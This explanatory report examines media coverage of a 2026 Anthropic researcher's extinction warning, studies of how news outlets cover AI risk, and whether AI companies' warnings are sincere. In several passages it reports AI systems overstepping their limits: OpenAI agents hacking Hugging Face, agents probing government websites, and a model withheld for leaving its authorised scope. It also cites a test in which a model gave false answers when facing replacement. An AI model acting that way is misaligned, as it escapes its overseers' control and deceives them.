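Retellings also changed the deadline. Novara Media's headline, *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’*, puts "Within a Decade" inside the quotation marks, although Coxon wrote "by the end of the decade", which is about six years sooner. *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* (Gilman, 2026) makes the opposite mistake, changing Hubinger's estimate from the next ten years to "this decade".

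Hubinger had used "we" for the belief that AI could kill everyone and "I" for the probability. On PBS News Hour, Ramkumar turned his personal estimate into a shared one, paraphrasing him as saying "We think there's a more than 10 percent chance". The presenter, Geoff Bennett, then attributed the estimate to Coxon, saying "he says that there's a roughly 10 percent chance". Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’* was more careful and presented the number as Hubinger's own.

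Reports differed most in whether they mentioned that the warning did not apply to today's systems. Coxon told CNN's Anderson Cooper, "Right now there's no risk of extinction." He said the worst today's models could do was perhaps hack into something and damage infrastructure. International Business Times included this, but well below a headline ending in "by 2030". Gonzales made the same point in the third paragraph, and Open Magazine explained that Coxon was not talking about today's chatbots. NDTV quoted Hubinger's similar remark that "the risk from present models is low".

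LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* and Mint's article described the dangers of future systems but did not add that Coxon saw no extinction risk from present ones. LBC appears to have published before the CNN interview, which partly excuses the omission. The headline of CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026) at least puts the danger in the future with the word "grow". But CBS News chose as its summary line Coxon's remark that AI development "doesn't look that different from" *The Terminator*.

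His criticism of Anthropic was also milder than the most quoted lines suggested. He had written that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was "acting responsibly". But he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, and told WIRED that it was "far and away the most responsible player" of the two, according to Gonzales. He worried that competition would eventually force any company to cut corners. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* explained this properly and noted that he had not called either company's safety work fake. Axios nonetheless called him a whistleblower in its headline, a label he rejects because he revealed no company secrets.

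Coxon argued that private companies should not be making these decisions alone, and that governments or a coordinated slowdown would have to restrain all of them. A reader who saw only the headlines could easily have concluded instead that an insider had exposed misconduct at Anthropic.

### What followed and what the thread caused

Some of the political efforts that people now associate with Coxon began before he resigned. The Wall Street Journal's article on the resignation mentions that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill the previous week to ban superintelligence permanently and pause model development until a regulator had set new rules. It also quotes a blog post from Sunday 6 September in which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for a coordinated slowdown. More than 1,000 AI researchers, including Coxon, Pachocki and Anthropic's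 chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already signed a statement asking governments to prepare a way to slow AI down.

Lichtenberg lists Sanders among the politicians who responded to the thread within about 48 hours, but Sanders's bill cannot have been a response to it. Others on the list are better evidence that the thread got politicians talking. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence.

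Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September, four days after the resignation. In it, he called on AI companies to jointly slow the development of their most powerful models. The news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026) that he proposed three steps: placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed only to the first. Kleine Zeitung lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk among those who backed him.

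The timing suggests that Coxon's thread was connected to the essay, and Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. The thread may explain why Amodei published that weekend and why so many people paid attention. It is much less likely to explain why he held the view, because he had already urged the industry to slow down before Coxon resigned.

Governments did not follow the companies' lead. According to the Hindustan Times profile, President Trump said a "strong and smart" president was the only guardrail the United States needed, and China dismissed the American executives' concerns as "fearmongering". The same profile says the global reckoning over AI "all started with a guy nobody had ever heard of", which overlooks the bill, the statement and Pachocki's post.

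Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September, the Associated Press reported. Six days later, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on AI that covers internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight, according to the agency's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). On 5 October, the New York City Council held a hearing on AI risk with witnesses including recently departed AI company employees, the broadcaster KSAT reported.

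The later events are harder to credit to Coxon. By 25 September, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites, and it had paused training of its latest models. Officials therefore had new reasons to act that did not depend on anyone's resignation. The thread probably made the subject politically harder to ignore, but the order of events is not enough to determine how much harder.

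### Did journalists ask for evidence?

The coverage soon drew criticism. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, complained that journalists "parrot the round numbers and seldom ask for evidence". He called the result criti-hype, Lee Vinsel's word for criticism that accepts and spreads a technology promoter's inflated claims. According to the standfirst of Linehan (2026), *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, the coverage "leaves us uncomfortably short on answers". Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, called the news cycle a work of fiction that let media outlets chase clicks without challenging wealth or power.

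Some journalists had made similar points within two days of the resignation. Forlini quoted Taylor Lorenz, who accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News, who said Coxon was not revealing any non-public information. Gizmodo's first-day report, *‘The People Building AI Earnestly Believe That It Could Kill Us All’*, challenged Coxon's claim that no other human activity was as dangerous by mentioning a war involving the country with the world's largest nuclear arsenal.

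Several interviewers pressed Coxon too, so it is unfair to say that the press simply repeated him. TIME put Lorenz's criticism to him, and he replied that the word "doomer" was "kind of insane" given what the companies' own chief executives say in public. Baier asked about outside help. On PBS News Hour, Bennett asked Ramkumar whether AI companies raise the alarm to shape regulation in their own interest. Coxon also conceded in an interview that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety.

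These questions were mostly about Coxon's motives, his publicity and the conduct of the companies. Jones's complaint is much stronger when applied to the percentage. That figure came from Hubinger, but most of the interviews were with Coxon, and outlets widely repeated it without explaining how Hubinger had reached it. No document could have proved his forecast, but a reporter could have asked him which steps he thought were likely, how he had combined them, and what would make him lower the number.

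The critics were not always careful either. Jones objected to round numbers but changed "greater than 10%" to "10%" in the same article. He published it on the website of Pull the Plug, a group that campaigns on AI. Bode wrote that Coxon's main concern was that software "has gone sentient" and was already improving itself, which is close to the opposite of what Coxon told CNN. He also mocked Coxon's four months at Anthropic without mentioning Coxon's earlier work at OpenAI. But he was right that Coxon had offered no evidence for the prediction. Bode also complained on 24 September that no regulation had followed, and this remained largely true after an accord was signed five days later, because the accord was voluntary.

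## What do news outlets say about future AI risks?

Researchers who counted news articles from 2021 to 2024 found that the outlets they studied wrote mostly about AI products, business and harms that were already happening. Only a small share of articles mentioned extinction or a loss of control over AI. By contrast, someone who followed the news in September 2026 could reasonably conclude that the press is full of warnings about AI doom.

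The figures come from content analyses, in which researchers collect a sample of articles and sort them by fixed rules, for example by whether each mentions a risk. Readers need to know the sample and the rules to interpret a percentage from such a study.

### Three American newspapers before ChatGPT

*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) examines 208 articles about AI that The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal published between July 2021 and June 2022. Three graduate students coded the articles for 40 features and generally agreed when they coded the same ones. Benefits were more prominent than costs in 46% of the articles, and costs were more prominent in 37%. Almost half the articles came from The Wall Street Journal, which was by far the most positive of the three papers. Half of The Washington Post's articles stressed costs.

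Most of the drawbacks of AI that the articles mentioned were mundane. Just over half the articles mentioned technical shortcomings, a quarter bias or inequality, and a fifth surveillance or privacy. About 9% raised unforeseen risks or runaway technology, but only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. Only five mentioned mass unemployment, a common prediction about AI in the 2010s. The word "superintelligence" hardly appeared, and journalists who used it tended to criticise the idea as unrealistic.

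Nine in ten of the papers' articles concentrated on current AI products and uses. Only five were mainly about the future, and four of those stressed benefits. Other articles briefly compared the present with the future, and most of these predicted that AI would improve. Gloomy coverage was often about AI falling short of its promises. A 2021 New York Times article, for example, called IBM's Watson system "a sobering example of the pitfalls of technological hype".

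This is good evidence that these newspapers were not preoccupied with doom before ChatGPT. It is weak evidence about later coverage, because the sample ends five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The three newspapers published far more about AI in 2023, and Vicsek and colleagues think the later articles probably discussed catastrophe more.

### How often does extinction come up?

When news outlets describe negative impacts of AI, they rarely mention existential risk. The best available figure comes from *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), which examined 42,853 English-language articles about AI that outlets in 27 countries published online between January 2022 and October 2024. GPT-4o identified the articles that described a negative impact of AI and sorted those impacts into categories. Of these 16,312 articles, 7.24% mentioned an existential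 risk and just under 2% mentioned environmental risks. Half mentioned societal risks, such as job losses and election manipulation, and a third mentioned legal and rights-related risks, such as privacy violations and discrimination.

The 7% figure is easy to misquote because it is a share of only the articles that mentioned a harm. Among all the AI articles collected, the share is less than 3%. The category also covered more than extinction, including a loss of control that leads to war or cyber conflict and AI systems that work against human interests.

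GPT-4o also chose a clearly wrong category for 14.6% of the 1,060 impacts that two of the researchers had labelled by hand. The researchers dropped the categories it handled worst, but kept existential risk because the model had found at least 70% of the cases that the human coders found. The true share could therefore be noticeably higher or lower than 7%. But even if it were twice as high, economic risks would still have appeared in far more articles.

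European and Middle Eastern outlets mentioned existential risk most often, in about 9% of their articles on negative impacts, and African outlets mentioned it least.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same researchers, looks more closely at the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. Its sample contained 12,385 articles describing negative impacts of AI, from 105 outlets over the same period. GPT-4o sorted the impacts into seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 existing classifications of AI risks. GPT-4o scored 0.90 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed cases and wrong labels, up from 0.60 on the 27-country sample.

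The countries differed most in their coverage of socioeconomic and environmental harms, which appeared in 45% of the South African articles but 25% of the Israeli ones. These harms were the most common category in South Africa and the United States. Journalists in the other four countries wrote more often about malicious use, which covers disinformation, cyberattacks and manipulation.

This scheme puts extinction under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", along with ordinary problems such as unreliable chatbots. That category appeared in 20% of the American articles, but the share about losing control of AI was much smaller.

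The two studies shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other. The same team did both, using articles from the same news database and the same months, and many of the articles probably appear in both.

### Left and right

Allaham and colleagues also compared US outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Right-leaning outlets wrote about malicious use in 43% of their articles and left-leaning outlets in 36%, but the two groups differed more in the kinds of misuse they described. Right-leaning outlets worried that governments and companies would use AI to suppress conservative views, while left-leaning outlets worried that AI would spread far-right content and false claims of voter fraud.

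The same thing happened with discrimination. Right-leaning outlets complained that Google's Gemini had shown America's founding fathers as people of colour. Left-leaning outlets reported that police had arrested Porscha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after a facial recognition tool wrongly matched her to a carjacking suspect. A count of articles on "discrimination" would group these complaints together, although the people making them want quite different things done about AI.

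On safety, the right-leaning outlets wrote more about mass harm and extinction, while the left-leaning outlets wrote more about the weak safeguards on existing chatbots. That contrast comes from selected examples. As a rough check, Allaham and colleagues' 27-country study found existential risk in 9.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets and 6.8% of those from left-leaning outlets. The gap is small enough that GPT-4o's errors could account for some of it, but the figures do suggest that left-leaning outlets were not the main source of extinction stories in these years.

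### Did the tone change after ChatGPT?

*An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024) compared newspaper headlines about AI from the six months before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with those from the six months after. The sample contains 1,682 headlines from ten newspapers, one national and one regional from each of the United States, Britain, Spain, France and Germany. The papers published 273 of these headlines in the first six months and 1,409 in the second. Negative sentiment rose by 59% and positive sentiment fell by 26%.

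The researchers also scored each headline for "AI anxiety", their term for the unease a headline conveys when it presents AI as autonomous and alien. They used software to look for features such as AI as the subject of the sentence, words about the future or uncertainty, and question marks. After ChatGPT's release, average scores rose by 61% in the regional papers but fell by 7% in the national ones.

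The index is not a very reliable measure, though, because its components were only weakly related to one another and several of them are signs of clickbait. A headline like "Will ChatGPT change your holiday plans?" could score quite high without mentioning any danger. Changes in sentiment are also hard to interpret, because a headline about students cheating is negative but has nothing to do with extinction.

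João Magalhães of the University of Manchester and Rik Smit of the University of Groningen took a more interpretive approach to coverage from June 2020 to September 2023 in The New York Times, the Netherlands' De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes this coverage as a "mediated technological drama" in which governments, companies, experts and citizens struggle over AI, and journalists take part in the story they are reporting. All three newspapers compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change.

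Magalhães and Smit found that the newspapers tended to treat AI's arrival as unavoidable and its outcome as uncertain. This helps explain how a newspaper can sound both excited and frightened about AI, since both reactions assume that someone will build it.

Their account is compatible with the low counts, because a comparison with nuclear weapons can recur in every newspaper and still appear in a small minority of articles. The university's summary describes the theme but doesn't measure how common it was. Magalhães also argues that by presenting AI as inevitable, journalists "ended up serving the interests of Big Tech". That is possible, but the text of the articles alone can't establish what effects the coverage had.

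### What the samples miss

None of these samples goes beyond October 2024, so they miss *AI 2027*, the hacking of Hugging Face and the Coxon story. Newspapers may well mention extinction far more often now, so it would be a mistake to use figures from 2022 to dismiss complaints about coverage in September 2026.

The samples also underrepresent some outlets. Allaham and colleagues could collect the text of only 26% of the articles they had links for in the 27-country study, mostly because of paywalls and dead pages, and 17.5% in the six-country study. Many of the missing articles would have come from elite newspapers like those Vicsek and colleagues studied, so the two projects partly fill each other's gaps, but both covered only English-language articles. None of the studies above covers television, podcasts or social media, although Coxon's warning spread first on X.

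Counting articles does not measure how many people read them. A front-page story about extinction counts the same as a short item about a chip factory. The belief that the press is full of AI doom could therefore be accurate for the coverage many people see, even if it is wrong about what outlets publish overall. To test this, researchers would need to weight each article by the size of its audience.

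### Who gets quoted?

Developers and other business people have long been prominent in AI news. In 2018, researchers at the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism in Oxford called British coverage "an industry-led debate". According to Vicsek and colleagues, their study found that business people were among the most quoted sources and that articles quoting them tended to be more positive. Allaham and colleagues note that it also found right-leaning outlets stressed economics and national security, while left-leaning outlets stressed discrimination and privacy.

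The label "AI" may have changed which sources journalists use. *AI Hype in Journalism* (Dodds, Mine and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier stories about automation relied on government officials and administrators, and that technology executives replaced them once journalists began to present the subject as AI. Tech Policy Press' *interrogating mainstream reporting on artificial intelligence* made a related criticism of The New York Times, finding that its AI coverage centred on companies and their continuing storylines.

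Of the 208 articles from the three American newspapers in 2021–22, 155 quoted a company employee. Researchers and other experts from outside business appeared in 134, politicians and officials in 35, and former company employees in 32. Activists appeared in only eight, seven of which stressed AI's downsides.

A source's employer does not always reveal their interests. A university researcher who has spent years on a system, and perhaps hopes for more funding, may be as keen on it as the company's sales staff. Vicsek and colleagues therefore also looked at whether the people quoted had a stake in the AI product under discussion, wherever they worked. Those with a stake differed greatly in tone from those without one.

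| Whom the article quotes | Number of articles | Mostly benefits | Mostly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Only people without a stake, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

Adding an independent voice surely makes some articles more critical, but an article's subject also affects who gets quoted. A journalist covering a product launch will call the company, while one covering a wrongful arrest will call the victim's lawyer, and the second article would be more negative whoever the journalist called. The study can't separate the effect of the source from the effect of the subject.

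Among articles that quoted only interested parties, 21% still stressed costs, mostly because journalists supplied the criticism themselves. The share was 38% at The New York Times but only 7% at The Wall Street Journal, although with 52 articles split among three papers, these percentages are based on only a few cases.

The pattern in the table only partly fits warnings of catastrophe. In 2021 and 2022, people with a stake in AI mostly talked about how useful it was. By September 2026, some of the most alarming quotations in the news came from people who were still building it. Relying heavily on industry sources can therefore make coverage more frightening or more cheerful, and either way the industry defines what the story is about. Coxon fits the older pattern better, since 56% of articles that quoted former employees stressed costs.

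Journalists also indicate who should deal with a problem. *Framing Generative AI* (Lee and Park, 2026) analysed articles about generative AI in The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal. The two newspapers most often discussed its effects on society and the economy, and they more often held society than individuals responsible for its ethical problems. That is reasonable for a problem such as mass job losses, but less so when a few identifiable executives decide what to build.

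### Robots and human-like verbs

Journalists had images of powerful machines to draw on long before convincing chatbots existed. *An Alien in the Newsroom* reviews earlier research on the "scary robots" of popular stories and on the human-like pictures that often illustrate AI news. It also quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who wrote in 2023 that "We have just encountered an alien intelligence". The word "encountered" misleadingly suggests that people came across AI, when in fact they built it and so can be held responsible for it.

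References to science fiction in news about AI can promote a product or frighten people. A 2022 Wall Street Journal article about Amazon's plan to have its Alexa assistant imitate the voices of dead relatives included the line "our dreams and science fiction are becoming a reality". In a Washington Post column that month about what would follow if a Google chatbot were truly alive, the columnist wondered whether humans had "spawned something we cannot govern". Vicsek and colleagues found both kinds of language rare in their sample. The grand promises about AI mostly took up a sentence or two and came from people in the industry.

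Describing AI with human-like verbs is subtler than illustrating it with pictures of robots. In *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, Nguyen and Wischnewski (2026) looked for such verbs in 18,032 English-language articles about AI, published between 2022 and 2024 by 15 outlets in Europe, Asia and North America. They used software to identify 1,631 articles mainly about language models and pick out sentences in which a model was the grammatical subject. They then analyzed these sentences using a dictionary of words for mental activity and coding by hand.

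The researchers distinguished language that presents a model as doing something, such as "ChatGPT wrote the essay", from language that attributes a mind to it, such as "ChatGPT thinks the essay is weak". The first kind appeared in 45.5% of the articles about language models. The second appeared in 144 articles, or 8.8% of those about language models and 0.8% of the whole sample. The researchers found no articles that described a model as having emotions.

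These figures suggest that journalists described language models as having minds less often than critics of the press might expect. Such descriptions varied more by outlet than by region and were more common at The New York Times, The Straits Times and the news agency AFP, according to a summary of Nguyen and Wischnewski's study. But only about 6% of the sentences with a language model as their subject explicitly denied that it had mental abilities, for instance by saying that it does not understand what it writes.

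Journalists who described AI in human terms did not always flatter it or make it sound dangerous. Some repeated a company's description of its product, and others used familiar shorthand. A few used human terms to criticize the industry, calling chatbots "bullshitters". Counting these terms therefore can't measure how much hype or fear the coverage contained.

Wording matters most when a story is about a possible danger, because a verb can imply a motive that nobody has shown. An invented example is the headline "AI lies to its makers to avoid being switched off". A more neutral version would be "In a test that researchers designed to provoke deception, a language model produced false answers when its input included a plan to replace it". This version is duller and much too long for a headline, but it makes clear that researchers set up a test, and it drops the claim that the model was trying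 to save itself. It still includes the false answers, which readers can still find worrying.

Some active verbs describe AI behavior accurately. "Hacked" was the right word when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and a vaguer one would have hidden how serious the incident was. A journalist would need a very different kind of evidence to write that the agents "wanted revenge".

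## Are AI companies and their staff sincere when they warn of catastrophe?

People who build AI may warn about it for four main reasons: to advertise their product's power, to encourage rules that suit established firms, to protect their companies from later blame, or simply because they believe what they say. Outsiders can't observe motives, but they can see some of what companies and their staff do, and each motive makes some conduct more likely. The evidence of sincerity is better for some individual employees than for their employers.

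### Warnings as advertising

In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, argues that warnings of catastrophe help to sell AI, "intentional or not". He says the industry's huge spending will pay off only if people adopt AI in nearly every part of their lives, and that they will do so only if they think the technology is extraordinary. Warnings that it could kill everyone make it sound extraordinary, and Serazio jokes that if AI can wipe out civilisation, it can surely handle some work emails. He does not accuse Coxon of lying.

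Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that when insiders predict extinction, they mean that their own work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. Marx (2026) says in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that stories of rogue agents attract the press and impress investors. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne, told Gulf News in *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* that such stories help the companies "recruit certain types of folks".

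Critics often call the companies' warnings criti-hype, but Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, meant the word to describe a technology's critics, not its promoters. *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a Vice podcast episode about the idea, applied it to alarm about social media and genetics as well as AI. A critic can repeat a company's inflated claims in good faith, and may even think he is attacking the company. Jones uses the word for "hyperbolic self-criticism" by the companies, which is a different charge because it includes a motive.

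A lawsuit shows how Vinsel's version works. On 12 November 2026 four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI business. In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the groups' lawyers list the executives' most frightening predictions and then add, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." This is a clear case of criti-hype if the companies have exaggerated, but otherwise it is ordinary criticism. The label therefore can't show that a claim is inflated, because people must already know that to apply it properly.

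### Rules that suit large companies

The regulatory-advantage argument is that established firms talk about catastrophe to get rules that hurt their rivals more than themselves. A law requiring every developer to pay for a $5 million safety audit would hardly affect Anthropic, which had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, but it might stop a start-up from ever launching. When Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models, critics saw an attempt to keep competitors out.

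Another suspicion is that the companies want weak rules. In an essay for Flux about the 2023 extinction statement, a law professor who knows many of the signatories predicted that action on extinction would amount to vague white papers, workshops and donations to computer science labs. He thought these would cost the industry far less than dealing with biased systems, lost jobs and energy use. He found it telling that Altman signed the statement but also said OpenAI might leave Europe if the rules there became too burdensome.

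### Protection from blame

If a company warns investors about a danger, they will find it harder to claim later that it misled them. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company acknowledged such concerns even among its own staff.

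The language of catastrophe can also shift responsibility from engineers to software. *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026) makes this complaint about the many reports that described the Hugging Face attack as the work of an AI that had "gone rogue". Ball cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who pointed out that OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. By her account, the staff could have switched it off at any time if they had been paying attention.

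### Believing it

Ball, despite his headline, thinks Coxon and Hubinger acted in good faith. The law professor in Flux thinks the same of most people who signed the 2023 statement. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* gives the best argument against the marketing theory. Politicians responded to the September warnings by calling for hearings and pauses, just when AI companies needed rapid growth to justify their valuations and prepare to sell shares. The warnings would therefore be "a massive failure" as a way of attracting customers.

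Some of what the insiders said is also hard to explain as advertising. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", as The State of AI reported. In February 2015, ten months before he helped found OpenAI, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He had some commercial interest even then, since he also said that year that AI would probably end the world but that "there will be great companies created" in the meantime.

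The table shows what each motive, if it were the main one, would lead people to expect.

| Main motive | Conduct that would fit | Conduct that would be surprising |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion | Companies stress how powerful their models are, especially when raising money | Companies withhold finished models or admit they cannot control them |
| Favourable rules | Companies support rules that are weak or that smaller rivals struggle to meet | Companies support strict rules that mostly exempt smaller rivals |
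| Protection from blame | Companies put warnings in legal documents and describe failures as the AI's doing | Executives make vivid predictions that a court could use against them |
| Sincere belief | Companies and staff accept losses to reduce the danger | Companies drop safety commitments once these become expensive |

Continuing to build AI is not in the table because it could fit any of the four. Someone who sincerely fears AI may still build it because they believe others will build it anyway, and less carefully. This also makes sincerity hard to disprove.

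### Coxon's shares

Coxon's resignation is a costly signal, an act that is evidence that a speaker is sincere because it would be expensive for someone who did not believe the claim. Anthropic employees must stay six months before their shares vest, and Coxon left after four. Mint reported that he told Axios he therefore had nothing to gain from boosting the company's valuation.

Coxon had good reason to think the shares would be valuable. Anthropic (2026) had announced on 1 June that it had confidentially filed the first papers for a share sale. The company went public on 19 November, and its shares opened at $111.50, according to *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026). He could have kept his first shares by waiting another two months before posting the same thread.

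Big Technology mentions that speaking out can also bring podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups. Coxon may well benefit from some of these, but they were far less certain than the shares, so his resignation is good evidence that he meant what he wrote.

Coxon's departure is evidence about his own sincerity but not about Anthropic's, because the company did not choose to give up anything when he left. Hubinger's case is less clear because he kept his job. He risked embarrassing the company shortly before its share sale, but his candour also suited its reputation. The State of AI argues that talk of existential risk had for years helped to distinguish Anthropic as the safety-conscious developer.

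### Pauses and withheld models

OpenAI stopped some of its work more than once in 2026. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the company said on 18 August it had paused part of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, for models OpenAI meant to release. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September it announced a broader pause covering its most capable models. Reuters then reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

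These decisions to delay or withhold models are hard to explain as promotion, because the company loses sales and its rivals get time to catch up. Withholding a model can bring publicity, as it did in 2019, when OpenAI kept back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, from February to November for fear of misuse. But GPT-2 was a research project, while GPT-6.1 Astra would have been a commercial product.

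The pauses are weaker evidence that OpenAI fears extinction. They followed real incidents, and a company worried only about lawsuits, regulators and angry customers might have done the same, since an assistant that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product. The pauses do suggest that OpenAI took its current failures seriously enough to lose time over them, although outsiders had to rely largely on the company's own account of what it had stopped.

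In a different dispute in February, Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for all lawful purposes, because these would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War declared the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan reported that Anthropic warned in its filing that the dispute could seriously damage its reputation however the court cases ended. The refusal suggests that Anthropic will sometimes give up business on principle, though that principle concerned how people use AI, not whether AI escapes their control.

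### The pledge that Anthropic removed

In the same month, Anthropic withdrew a promise that would have been a much better test of its sincerity. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, it had committed to pause development if the safeguards required for more capable models were not ready. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that commitment. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

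People who sincerely fear AI could defend the change. If rivals carry on, a pause by one careful company may not make anyone safer, and the company loses its influence over how others develop the technology. But competition is what would make a pause a sacrifice, so a promise that lapses when rivals are close is weak evidence of sincerity. The change is strong evidence that Anthropic limits what it will sacrifice alone, but much weaker evidence that its staff never believed the warnings.

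*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on an effective altruism forum, alleges more broadly that Anthropic quietly weakened the policy over time, for instance by removing a commitment to define the safeguards for the next level of capability before training models at the current one. The post concludes that the company's real mission is commercial and strategic. The policy changes can't prove that, since a company under competitive pressure might make the same changes reluctantly.

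On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Dario Amodei promised that the company would pace its training and release of models, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they were safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He also promised that it would not bend to business or political pressure. The earlier pledge had sounded firm as well. The new one will become evidence of sincerity if Anthropic holds back a profitable model while a rival releases one.

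### Selling shares in a dangerous technology

Anthropic described the dangers of AI at great length while it asked investors for money, but the length means less than it seems to. Risks took up 93 of the 335 pages in its October filing, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Jay Ritter, an expert on share sales at the University of Florida, told CBS News in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted 69,800 words on risk in Anthropic's filing and 50,400 in one from Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers.

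Anthropic's filing was unusual in admitting that its models' abilities might advance faster than its safety measures, and that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. The State of AI had argued before the filing that existential risk was easy to discuss until directors had to sign a legal document about it. The directors did sign, which is some evidence of sincerity. But companies get into trouble with investors mainly for leaving risks out, so lawyers would probably have included extinction even if the directors thought it very unlikely.

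A desire to avoid blame explains the filing better than it explains the interviews. The nonprofit groups now cite Altman's 2015 remarks, Amodei's 25% estimate and the admission about insurance as evidence that the companies knew what they were doing. No court has ruled on these claims, and the executives may not have foreseen such a lawsuit. Still, someone whose main aim was to avoid liability would probably not estimate the odds of disaster on television.

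The warnings did not put investors off. Anthropic had expected to sell its shares for $70 to $78 each but sold them for $83 and raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). This weakens Big Technology's suggestion that the warnings could hurt the sale. But it does not show that they helped, because investors had a simpler reason to buy in Anthropic's revenue, which was about 13 times its level a year earlier.

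The founders presented the sale as consistent with their fears. In a letter to prospective shareholders, they wrote that they had started Anthropic largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and "avoid its dangers". Nearly all the money went to the company rather than to existing shareholders, so it can pay for safety research as well as more powerful models. But David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to "fund a race" while conceding that capability could outpace safety. Whether that is hypocritical depends on whether Anthropic's presence in the race makes the world safer, and the company has a very large financial interest in the answer being yes.

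### Which laws did they support?

California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, should have appealed to AI companies if they wanted strict rules that only they could meet, because it would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI opposed it in August 2024, saying such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic first asked legislators to weaken the bill, including its provisions for enforcement before any harm occurred, and then wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

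Anthropic endorsed SB 53, the milder law that followed, in September 2025. The law's main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so start-ups are exempt from most of them. The endorsement is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic was trying to shut out small rivals. It fits the Flux version of the argument better, because Anthropic was already publishing the kind of safety plans SB 53 requires.

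The forum post goes further, accusing Anthropic of lobbying against independent agencies and whistleblower protections while claiming to favour strong oversight. The whistleblower charge is hard to reconcile with SB 53, which protects whistleblowers. The post also accuses Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of falsely claiming that New York's RAISE Act would harm small companies.

OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in September 2026, Reuters reported. The company could sincerely want them, but a single national law might also spare it from following different rules in each state. Whether it supported a national law stricter than California's would be better evidence of its sincerity.

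Amodei and Altman both said they supported a coordinated slowdown, but their support raises similar doubts. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that even an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time to work on alignment. But if every company slows down together, the leading companies keep their lead. They also lose little by proposing a slowdown that depends on rivals who may never agree.

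### The interests of people who disagree

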